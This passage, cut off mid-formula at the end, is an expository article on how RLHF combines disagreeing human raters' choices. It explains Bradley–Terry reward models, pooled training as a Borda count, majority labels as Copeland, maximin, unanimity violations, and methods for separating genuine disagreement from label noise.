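# Maximin and other alternatives to averaging when human raters disagree

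## How do raters' choices train a model, and where does disagreement enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it because nobody can fully write down what makes an answer good, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The people who make these choices are raters, also called annotators or labellers in many papers.

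Raters often make conflicting choices, and a developer who trains one model for everybody has to combine those choices into a single target. The usual procedure fits one scoring model to all the choices and uses its scores as the target, without anyone choosing a rule for resolving the conflicts. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, including the maximin rule, which makes the result as good as possible for the worst-off group of raters.

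The method predates chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing contractors pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asking which was better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and their recipe became the standard one. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it alongside imitation of good example answers and training on problems whose answers a program can check. AI judges now make some of the comparisons that people once made. The leading companies do not publish the proportions, but Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Using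 an AI judge with a list of written principles does not remove the problem of disagreement. People still have to agree on the principles, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Training starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The model receives a prompt and produces two responses, and a rater marks the one they prefer. Raters may also see more than two responses at once. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses per prompt on about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is an efficient way to collect them.

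The comparisons then train a reward model. This is usually a second language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about how people compare things. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x:

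P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another is 50% if their rewards are equal, about 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. The Elo rating system in chess similarly uses a difference in points to predict who wins. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction.

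Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters really made come out as probable as possible. The standard way to do so is to minimise the logistic loss:

L(r) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The sum runs over all N comparisons in the data, y⁺ is the response the rater chose, y⁻ is the one the rater rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. If the reward model gave the rater's choice a probability of 90%, that comparison adds only 0.11 to the sum, but if it gave the choice 10%, the comparison adds 2.3. Confident wrong predictions add a lot to the sum, so the fitting procedure adjusts the rewards to avoid them.

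Each record in the data holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the formula does not depend on who chose. A reward model fitted in this way to everyone's choices together is a pooled reward model. When raters disagree, their records pull its rewards in opposite directions. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two responses, and 60 choose y₁ while 40 choose y₂. The loss on that pair is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing y₁ is exactly 0.6, which requires a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If 99 of the 100 had chosen y₁, the best gap would have been about 4.6. The 40 choices of y₂ affect the model only by reducing y₁'s lead.

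In the last stage the developer trains the language model itself against the reward model. The model in training is the policy, written π, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x))]

The first term is the average reward, taken over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy produces. In the second term π₀ is the reference model, the one the policy started from. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another: for each response, take the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), then average over the responses the policy produces. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The positive number β sets the price of moving away. (Some authors, Halpern and colleagues among them, write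 1/β where this formula has β, so a large β in their work means more drift instead of less.)

A reward model only approximates what raters like, so training hard against it tends to produce responses that score well without being good. The KL penalty limits this by keeping the trained model near the reference model.

The penalty also determines how strongly the trained policy favors a narrow majority's choice. The best policy for this objective gives each response its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For the pair that split raters 60 to 40, suppose the reference model produced each response half the time. With β = 1, the trained policy gives y₁ 60% of the time, which happens to match the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives y₁ more than 98% of the time. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, but dividing it by a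 smaller β increases its effect, so users who agree with the 40% minority hardly ever see the answer they prefer.

Raters often disagree. Among the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues, two people judging the same pair agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from coin-flipping. Agreement was similar in the more recent *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and all three agreed on only 57.8%. Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same pair, which often doesn't happen in training data. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most of their comparisons to save money, so most of the disagreement among those contractors never appeared in the data as split votes.

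### Aggregation rules and a running example

An aggregation rule, such as majority voting, is any procedure that combines many people's judgements into one collective result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of such rules, includes many others and proofs of what each can and cannot guarantee. Most of the debate about raters concerns two of them. The utilitarian rule chooses the policy with the highest average reward across raters. The maximin rule, also called egalitarian, chooses the policy whose worst-off group does best. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced the maximin rule to language-model training in *MaxMin-RLHF*, arguing that pooled training neglects minorities.

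A small example makes the rules easy to compare. It has one prompt and three possible responses, X, Y and Z. Group A contains 60% of the raters, and group B contains the other 40%. Everyone within a group has the same rewards.

| Response | Reward for group A (60%) | Reward for group B (40%) | Average across raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 6.4 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

Group A prefers X, then Y, then Z. Group B prefers Y, then Z, then X. Weighting each group by its size gives averages of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 for X, 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4 for Y, and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Z. The utilitarian rule therefore picks X, which the larger group likes most and the smaller group likes least. Later sections apply other rules to the same numbers.

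The example assumes that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, and that a reward of 5 means as much to a member of B as to a member of A. In real training, the developer can't learn either of these things from raters' choices. In the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on the differences between rewards, so group B would make the same choices if its rewards were 101, 105 and 102.

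### Two readings of a split vote

By the Bradley–Terry formula, a member of A in this example picks X over Y more than 99% of the time, since the rewards differ by 6, and a member of B picks Y about 98% of the time. Across the whole pool, X wins about 61% of the comparisons. A population in which every rater picked X with a probability of 61% would produce the same figure, so one anonymous choice per rater cannot distinguish the two populations. Halpern and colleagues point out that, when choices split evenly, one comparison per person cannot distinguish a public that is indifferent from one divided between strong and opposite preferences.

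A split vote can be interpreted in two ways, both much older than machine learning. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) describe them in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*. In the first, some options are better than others regardless of what voters think, and each vote is a noisy estimate of that fact, so voting serves to find the truth. In the second, voters want different things and there is no correct answer behind their votes, so voting serves to find an acceptable compromise.

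Conitzer and Sandholm trace the view that disagreement is error to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in the eighteenth century imagined voters who each rank two candidates correctly with some probability above one half. If each rater is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right about 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 98% of the time. The outvoted minority loses nothing, because its members were mistaken and would say so on reflection. This kind of disagreement is label noise, which comes from slips, inattention and misread instructions.

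RLHF has treated disagreement between raters as error from early on. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%, which limits how far a few absurd labels can shift the rewards. Treating disagreement as error is sensible for a video game or a robot doing a backflip, but developers then did the same for questions about politics, tone or offensive language, where it is much less obviously right. Halpern and colleagues describe standard methods as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

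Adding raters does not resolve genuine disagreement, meaning disagreement that remains when every rater has judged carefully. With a million raters in the same proportions as the example, the vote between X and Y would still be about 61 to 39. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which raters disagreed because of ambiguous wording, subjective interpretation and differing values, as well as mistakes.

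It is hard to tell whether disagreement in a given dataset reflects different judgments or mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that were each labeled by three annotators, where the difficult distinction was between hateful and merely offensive. A two-to-one vote might mean that the annotators drew that line in different places or that one of them misread the post, and three labels are not enough to tell which. Some cases fit neither explanation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same correct factual explanation 89 one time and 15 another. That person may have had no settled preference to respect or correct. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions.

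The choice of aggregation rule matters mainly when raters truly prefer different things. If all raters share one true reward and differ only by mistake, every group's true reward for a response is the same, so the average across groups equals the minimum, and the utilitarian and maximin rules pick the same response. Rules can still differ in how well they filter out errors, but that is a statistical question that a better model of the errors can answer. Such a model would not help in the running example, because neither group is wrong about what it likes. Choosing X gives group B a reward of 1 when it could have had 5, and choosing Y gives group A a reward of 4 when it could have had 10. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in their own work, writing that following the average rater may not be desirable where raters disagree, and that for text that mostly affects a minority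 group, a developer might want to give that group's raters extra weight.

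## What rule does a pooled reward model apply?

A pooled reward model gives each response one number, and these numbers rank responses by how often they win comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for RLHF. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. It differs from the utilitarian rule, which ranks responses by the average of the raters' own rewards.

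In an election, Borda's rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below them, and the candidate with the most points wins. In RLHF, a response's Borda score is the average probability that a rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, which differs from the election version only in scale.

### Why fitted rewards follow Borda scores

The proof takes one derivative. Fix a prompt, and suppose that the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any reward at all, independently of the others. The responses for comparison come from some distribution D. Write P(y ≻ z) for the probability that a rater drawn from the whole pool prefers y to z. The logistic loss then becomes

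L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))]

where the average runs over responses y and z drawn independently from D. Now vary the reward of a single response y and hold the others still. Each pairing of y with some z enters the loss twice, once with y as the winner and once with y as the loser, and the two derivatives combine neatly:

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

Inside the brackets, the first term is the predicted probability that y beats z, and the second is the true one. At the minimum this derivative is zero for every y. So the fitted rewards, written r*, satisfy

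Borda(y) = E_z[P(y ≻ z)] = E_z[σ(r*(y) − r*(z))]

The fitted model can therefore be wrong about every individual comparison, as long as it matches each response's average win rate. To see how it ranks responses, define f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r*(z))], so that the equation becomes Borda(y) = f(r*(y)). Each term σ(t − r*(z)) increases with t, so f is strictly increasing. One response therefore has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

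A response that won every comparison would need an infinite reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on squared rewards, and the two rankings still agree.

Most of this is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, and it appears again in Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in 2009 in nearly the form above. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to raters who want different things and a reward model with no record of who is choosing. They call such missing information hidden context. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the more general point that a loss function acts as an aggregation rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

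### The running example under pooling

In the example from the first section, the Bradley–Terry formula gives these probabilities for each pair.

| Comparison | Group A (60%) | Group B (40%) | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| X preferred to Y | 99.8% | 1.8% | 60.6% |
| X preferred to Z | over 99.9% | 26.9% | 70.8% |
| Y preferred to Z | 98.2% | 95.3% | 97.0% |

If the developer draws pairs uniformly, the Borda score of X is the average of 0.606 and 0.708, or about 0.66. Y loses most of its comparisons with X but wins almost all of those with Z, so its score is the average of 0.394 and 0.970, or about 0.68. Z scores 0.16. Pooling therefore picks Y, although X has the higher average reward (6.4 against 4.4) and wins about 61% of their comparisons.

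With Z's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are 1.69 for Y and 1.61 for X. These imply that Y beats X 52% of the time, but the true figure is 39%. A small β magnifies even this 0.08 gap, as it did for the 60-to-40 split. If the reference model produces each response a third of the time, a policy trained with β = 0.1 produces Y about 69% of the time and X about 31%.

Y wins only because the responses include Z, which is neither group's favourite. Both groups prefer Y to Z, but group B prefers Z to X, which lowers X's score. Without Z, pooling would pick X, which beats Y 61 to 39. X would also come first if Z made up less than about 29% of the sampled responses, instead of a third. Adding a paraphrase of X that raters treat exactly like X would be enough, since Z's share would drop to a quarter and X would score 0.60 to Y's 0.59. Because the result depends on the other options in this way,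 raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, for instance by pretending to like Z.

This is a practical worry because language models produce many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-copies of an answer often reflects how the developer sampled and filtered responses, and has little to do with what people like. They describe a corrected loss, by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, that gives less weight to responses with many others close to them. The correction works, but the developer must first decide which responses count as close.

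### When pooling recovers the average reward

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe one condition under which pooling does rank responses by average reward. A rater's deviation is their reward for a response minus the average across raters. If the deviations are independent from one response to the next and follow the same distribution, and that distribution is not too oddly shaped, the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average reward. Ordinary carelessness, which affects all responses alike, fits this condition fairly well.

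When people genuinely disagree, they often split sharply over some responses and hardly at all over others. In the running example, group A's reward for X is 3.6 above the average and group B's is 5.4 below it. For Y, group A's reward is only 0.4 below the average and group B's is only 0.6 above it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the failure with an imaginary assistant that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else. Training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money. If seeing the information lowered reward by 1 point for 80% of users and raised it by 10 for the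 other 20%, the average effect would be a gain of 1.2, yet 80% of the choices would be against showing it.

Strong preferences count for little more than mild ones under this rule. Group A picks X over Y almost every time, so raising A's reward for X from 10 to 1,000 would lift X's average to 600.4 but leave its Borda score practically unchanged. The Borda score depends on where a response stands in each rater's own ranking, so pooling gives extreme rewards less weight than an average would. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not consider this purely a defect, because a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

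Pooling departs from the average in opposite directions in the two examples. In the Pell Grant case, it follows the majority and drops something a minority badly needs, while in the running example it picks the response that the minority likes best. So the complaint that pooled training neglects minorities holds for some datasets but not others.

Checking that majorities agree with the averages wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the running example, a majority prefers X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z, which matches the order of the average rewards, but pooling still ranks Y above X. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist.

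A cleverer method can't reliably extract the average from the same data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that turns comparisons into a fixed ranking will rank the average rewards of some population wrongly, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. The reason is easiest to see when raters always pick the response they like better. If group A's reward for X falls from 10 to 6, group A still prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so the comparison data stay the same. But X's average falls from 6.4 to 4.0, below Y's 4.4, and the utilitarian rule now picks Y.

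Bradley–Terry raters do reveal something about the strength of their preferences, because people with weak preferences reverse their choices more often. Pooling the choices hides this information. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical win probabilities and still have different average rewards. Collecting several choices from each person and keeping them together helps. According to the same survey, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences under certain assumptions about the structure of rewards. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many comparisons a developer needs from each user to estimate the average. With anonymous choices, a developer can at most limit the worst-case loss of average reward, which theorists measure by a ratio called distortion.

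### The case for Borda

A developer might not want the average. In the running example, Y gives the two groups 4 and 5, while X gives them 10 and 1, and plenty of people would call Y the better answer to give everyone. Borda's rule tends to favour responses like Y. Halpern and colleagues describe it as rewarding broad acceptability, because it favours compromises that no group strongly objects to over polarising responses.

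Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, imagine five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Counting pairwise wins gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so Borda picks red even though three of the five like blue best. Maura-Rivero and colleagues find this counterintuitive. But red is everyone's first or second choice and two people rank blue last, so someone painting a shared office might well choose red.

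The classic objection to this rule is that it favours bland responses. A response that everybody finds passable can beat one that some people love and others dislike. That may be fine for explaining a tax form, but it works less well for choosing a poem.

### Majority labels turn Borda into Copeland

Before fitting a reward model, many developers ask several raters about each pair, keep the majority's choice as the label and treat the dissent as noise. Halpern and colleagues list a number of prominent projects that do this. Discarding the minority's votes changes the rule the model applies.

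After this step, one response in each pair always wins. A response's win rate is therefore the share of its rivals that it beats by majority, and by the same theorem the fitted rewards rank responses by that share. This is the Copeland rule, another standard voting method, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win. In the running example, X beats both of its rivals and Y beats only Z, so Copeland picks X. The paraphrase of X no longer changes the winner.

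Copeland gives the same result as the utilitarian rule here, but only by coincidence. A 51-to-49 vote now counts as much as a 99-to-1 vote. Group A has 60% of the raters and wins every pair, so the developer could have left out group B without changing the ranking. In the Pell Grant case, the labels would record that everyone opposes showing the information. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can thus remove a minority's influence completely.

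### How shared parameters can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its rewards from the same parameters, because it has to score responses that no rater has seen. With shared parameters, even a guarantee that seems basic can fail.

Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, guarantees that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Borda's rule and every other standard voting rule satisfy it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a pooled reward model can violate it. They studied linear reward models, which describe each response by a list of numbers (its features) and compute the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers. A developer gets such a model by freezing a language model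 and training only a final layer on top. For the logistic loss and a broad family of similar losses, they constructed raters and responses for which the best-fitting weights rank one response below another even though every rater prefers the first.

The mechanism shows up in an even smaller case from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. It has a single rater, two features, and weights whose overall length the developer fixes at 1. Here it is with numbers filled in. The rater's own weights are 0.5 and 1, and there are three responses:

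| Response | Features | Rater's own reward | Reward under the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | about 1.00 |
| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | about −0.09 |

The only rater prefers a to c and c to b. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which differs greatly from b and c in the first feature, while b and c differ only slightly from each other. The loss is lowest with nearly all the weight on the first feature, at weights of about 1.00 and 0.06. Those weights rank b above c, which contradicts the rater's preference.

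Hollender and Kraiczy compare the fixed length to a budget. Comparisons that point in a common direction in feature space, or that involve large differences, most influence how the fit uses it. The construction of Ge and colleagues has no imposed limit, but disagreement has the same effect. When some raters prefer a to b and others prefer b to a, a large reward gap in either direction makes some of those choices very improbable, which raises the loss.

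A more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind language models.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a richer description of responses can both improve and harm the fit. It separates responses that a cruder description lumps together, but the newly visible comparisons may form cycles. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. To match those votes, A's reward would have to exceed B's by log 2 (about 0.69), B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and C's would have to exceed A's by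 that amount too, which is impossible. In their experiments, which used simulated data and three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest for a description of intermediate size.

### Attempts to restore unanimity

Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues found that a linear reward model trained on them follows the majority's ranking whenever one exists and the model can express it. But every linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest can still violate unanimity. Their remedy builds a ranking from the top down. Each place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The method respects both unanimity and majorities, but it assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each rater's ranking exactly.

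Hollender and Kraiczy would rather keep ordinary training and change the data. They proved that a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the feature differences between compared responses are spread evenly across all directions and have the same length. Spreading the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. Even when both conditions hold, the fitted reward can contradict majorities, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether that is a flaw. With two groups of raters, a reward that always followed the majority would jump from one group's preferences to the other's as a group's share crossed 50%, and a blend of the two might be better.

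The most recent proposal makes no assumption about raters or data. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, allow a small correction to each response's linear reward. They then look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. Corrections exist only for responses in the dataset, so they can't be used to score new ones. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong, and the developer keeps only that part.

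Nasipuri and colleagues tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people debating a topic. In each vote, five people ranked four statements. A linear reward model with the usual logistic loss reversed 17.5% of the unanimous and majority preferences combined, and 2.2% of the unanimous ones alone. The new method reduced these rates to 1.4% and 0.4%. The test used the same comparisons the models had been fitted to, so it does not show whether the new method does better on responses that nobody has ranked.

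## How can genuine disagreement be told from label noise?

When raters disagree, a developer can remove the disagreement from the data or keep it. Removing it helps if a rater made a mistake, but if the raters all meant what they chose, it discards some of their preferences. There are several ways to find out which happened, and each relies on an assumption that the raters' choices alone can't confirm.

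### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on the causes of disagreement. It uses two datasets that consist mostly of real users' requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and either marked one as slightly or significantly better or declared a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response in about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between a rater's two scores shows which response they preferred. Earlier releases of both datasets contained only merged labels.

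Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs that drew only ties and slight preferences. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset.

| Class | Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
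|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
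| Refusals | One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair of responses can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%. Length was the most common cause. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and raters disagreed about which they preferred. Another prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

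Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and that most reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. The "errors" in the table are errors in the responses. A rater who overlooks one has made a mistake, but two raters can also notice the same false statement and weigh it differently.

This is good evidence that taste matters, but the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the raters. If one answer is long and the other short, a split vote looks like a disagreement about length even when one of the raters clicked the wrong button. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

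### How reward models score divided pairs

When raters are split over which of two responses is better, a pooled reward model ought to give both similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. They trained some on majority labels and others on every individual label, then checked 500 new pairs from each dataset.

The size of the reward gap between two responses did not help identify the pairs that strongly divided raters. The test measured how often a strongly divided pair had a smaller gap than a pair on which raters agreed, and guessing would score 0.5. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, while those trained on all the labels scored 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger published reward models also did no better than guessing on MultiPref, scoring 0.40 and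 0.49.

This is consistent with the calculation in the first section, where a 60-to-40 vote produced a gap of only 0.41, because that calculation concerned a pair whose votes the model had seen. For a new pair, the model has to predict the gap from the text, and these models evidently did not learn which texts divide people. Reward models that predict a distribution did better on the same test.

AI judges have a similar problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a widely used judging prompt, it named a winner instead of a tie for 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided raters and 73.1% of those with high agreement. Where raters had split over whether the model should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Replacing raters with such a judge removes their disagreement from the data without resolving it.

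### Asking the same rater twice

Asking the same person a question twice is a simple check for carelessness. In the running example, two raters drawn at random from the pool disagree about X and Y 48% of the time. A single rater who answers twice, without remembering the first answer, contradicts themselves less than 2% of the time, because both groups have strong preferences. If instead every rater picked X with 61% probability, people would contradict themselves exactly as often as they contradict each other.

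Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this comparison into a measurement. Let p be the probability that a particular rater picks the first response. Then

(disagreement between raters) − (disagreement of raters with themselves) = 2 · Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across raters. In the running example the difference is 46 percentage points, so almost all of the disagreement is lasting. If the difference is zero, all raters have the same p and the split is random.

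The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent once we know who the rater is. Memory breaks this assumption, because a rater who clicks the wrong button and later repeats the remembered answer looks like someone with a settled view. A long delay between the two questions helps with this, but not with a rater who misreads the instructions the same way both times. So Saravanan and colleagues don't claim that all lasting disagreement deserves respect.

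A third possibility is that some raters have no preference but the form makes them pick an answer. An even split could therefore mean that everyone is choosing noisily, that two camps firmly disagree, or that nobody cares. Asking raters the same question again does not separate noisy choices from forced ones, but letting them abstain does. With data on both repeat answers and abstentions, the developer can treat a pair as noisy, adapt the answer to the user, or ask people what they meant.

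Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data. By their formula, classifying a single pair with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 repeated answers and 61,000 single ones when the quantities lie 0.1 from the cut-offs. Those bounds are conservative, but no developer will collect anything close to that many answers for each pair. Averaging over many pairs is more realistic, and it shows how much of a dataset's disagreement is lasting, though not which pairs it affects.

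### Asking for reasons

Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal mistakes that repeating the labelling misses. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel et al., 2024) tried this on natural language inference, a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is holding a guitar on a stage" and the second is "The man is performing." One annotator might say that the second follows, because people perform on stages, while another might say that it doesn't, because he could be tuning the guitar. Both answers are reasonable, but an annotator who sees a contradiction because guitars are played sitting down has made a mistake.

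Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as genuine variation when the reasons for it are valid, and as an error when they are invalid. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, giving 7,732 judgments. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the data, reports that the second round took place two months later under blinded conditions.

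The second round comes close to the definition of label noise used here, because it lets annotators reject their own earlier labels on reflection. It also relies on people recognising a good reason for a label they would not have chosen, which is plausible for the man with the guitar. But on a question about religion or politics, annotators from the majority might reject a minority's reason because they don't share it. On matters of taste, the check can rule out few labels, because "I wanted a shorter answer" is nearly always a valid reason.

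The other obstacle is the amount of human work, since each item needs about 15 judgments on top of the written explanations. Automation may help. GPT-4, the best automatic system in the 2024 tests, was worse than people at finding errors, but today's models are far stronger.

### Models of rater error

A statistical model can also estimate how reliable each rater is from the existing labels. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method, which they designed to combine several doctors' assessments of the same patient. It assumes that each case has one true label and that each rater has fixed error rates. It starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's error rates against that guess, re-estimates the true labels with more weight on the accurate raters, and repeats these two steps until the results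 settle.

When raters choose between two options and are equally likely to err whichever is correct, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p/(1−p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. This is a sensible way to deal with careless raters and is often more accurate than a simple majority vote.

Weighting raters by their estimated accuracy works badly when a minority consistently wants something else. Suppose six raters belong to one group and four to another. The groups agree on 70% of questions and take opposite sides on the other 30%, and each rater gives their group's answer 99% of the time. The majority vote nearly always follows the larger group, so the procedure estimates that its members are 99% accurate and that members of the smaller group are about 70% accurate. Each member of the larger group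 gets a weight of 4.6, and each member of the smaller group gets 0.8. The smaller group makes up 40% of the raters but gets only about 11% of the total weight, so it has even less influence than under a plain majority vote, although its members make no more mistakes than anyone else.

More data would not correct this, because the model assumes that each item has only one true answer. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) suggest deciding case by case whether a task has a single correct label. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, but identifying sexist language draws on people's experience and beliefs, so disagreement there is worth keeping. Many tasks lie in between, and a small pilot study can show whether clearer instructions remove the disagreement.

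Making instructions clearer can also make them too strict. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university project that classified violence in television programmes. The researchers wrote strict rules that got their coders to agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders' agreement came from the rules and had little to do with how viewers see the programmes.

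Economists have studied models with several true preferences plus error. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, looks for the smallest number of preferences that leaves few choices unexplained. If the analyst allows only one preference, every deviation from it counts as a mistake, while adding a preference for every odd choice would fit all the data but be meaningless. Liang shows that keeping both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices low can recover the true number of preferences. The method assumes that there are only a few, so a very small minority's preference could still be mistaken for error.

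### How much random error matters

Reward models tolerate a lot of random error in their labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons from four public datasets. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data, and report that performance held up until they flipped 30–40% of the labels.

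Most of the models lost surprisingly little accuracy when 30% of labels were flipped. Of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, 14 kept at least 88% of their best accuracy, but the worst kept only 79%. A loss that large would take a reward model from being right 70% of the time to about 55%, which is close to guessing.

The reason is simple. If each choice flips with probability f, a response that used to win with probability p now wins with probability

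f + (1 − 2f) · p

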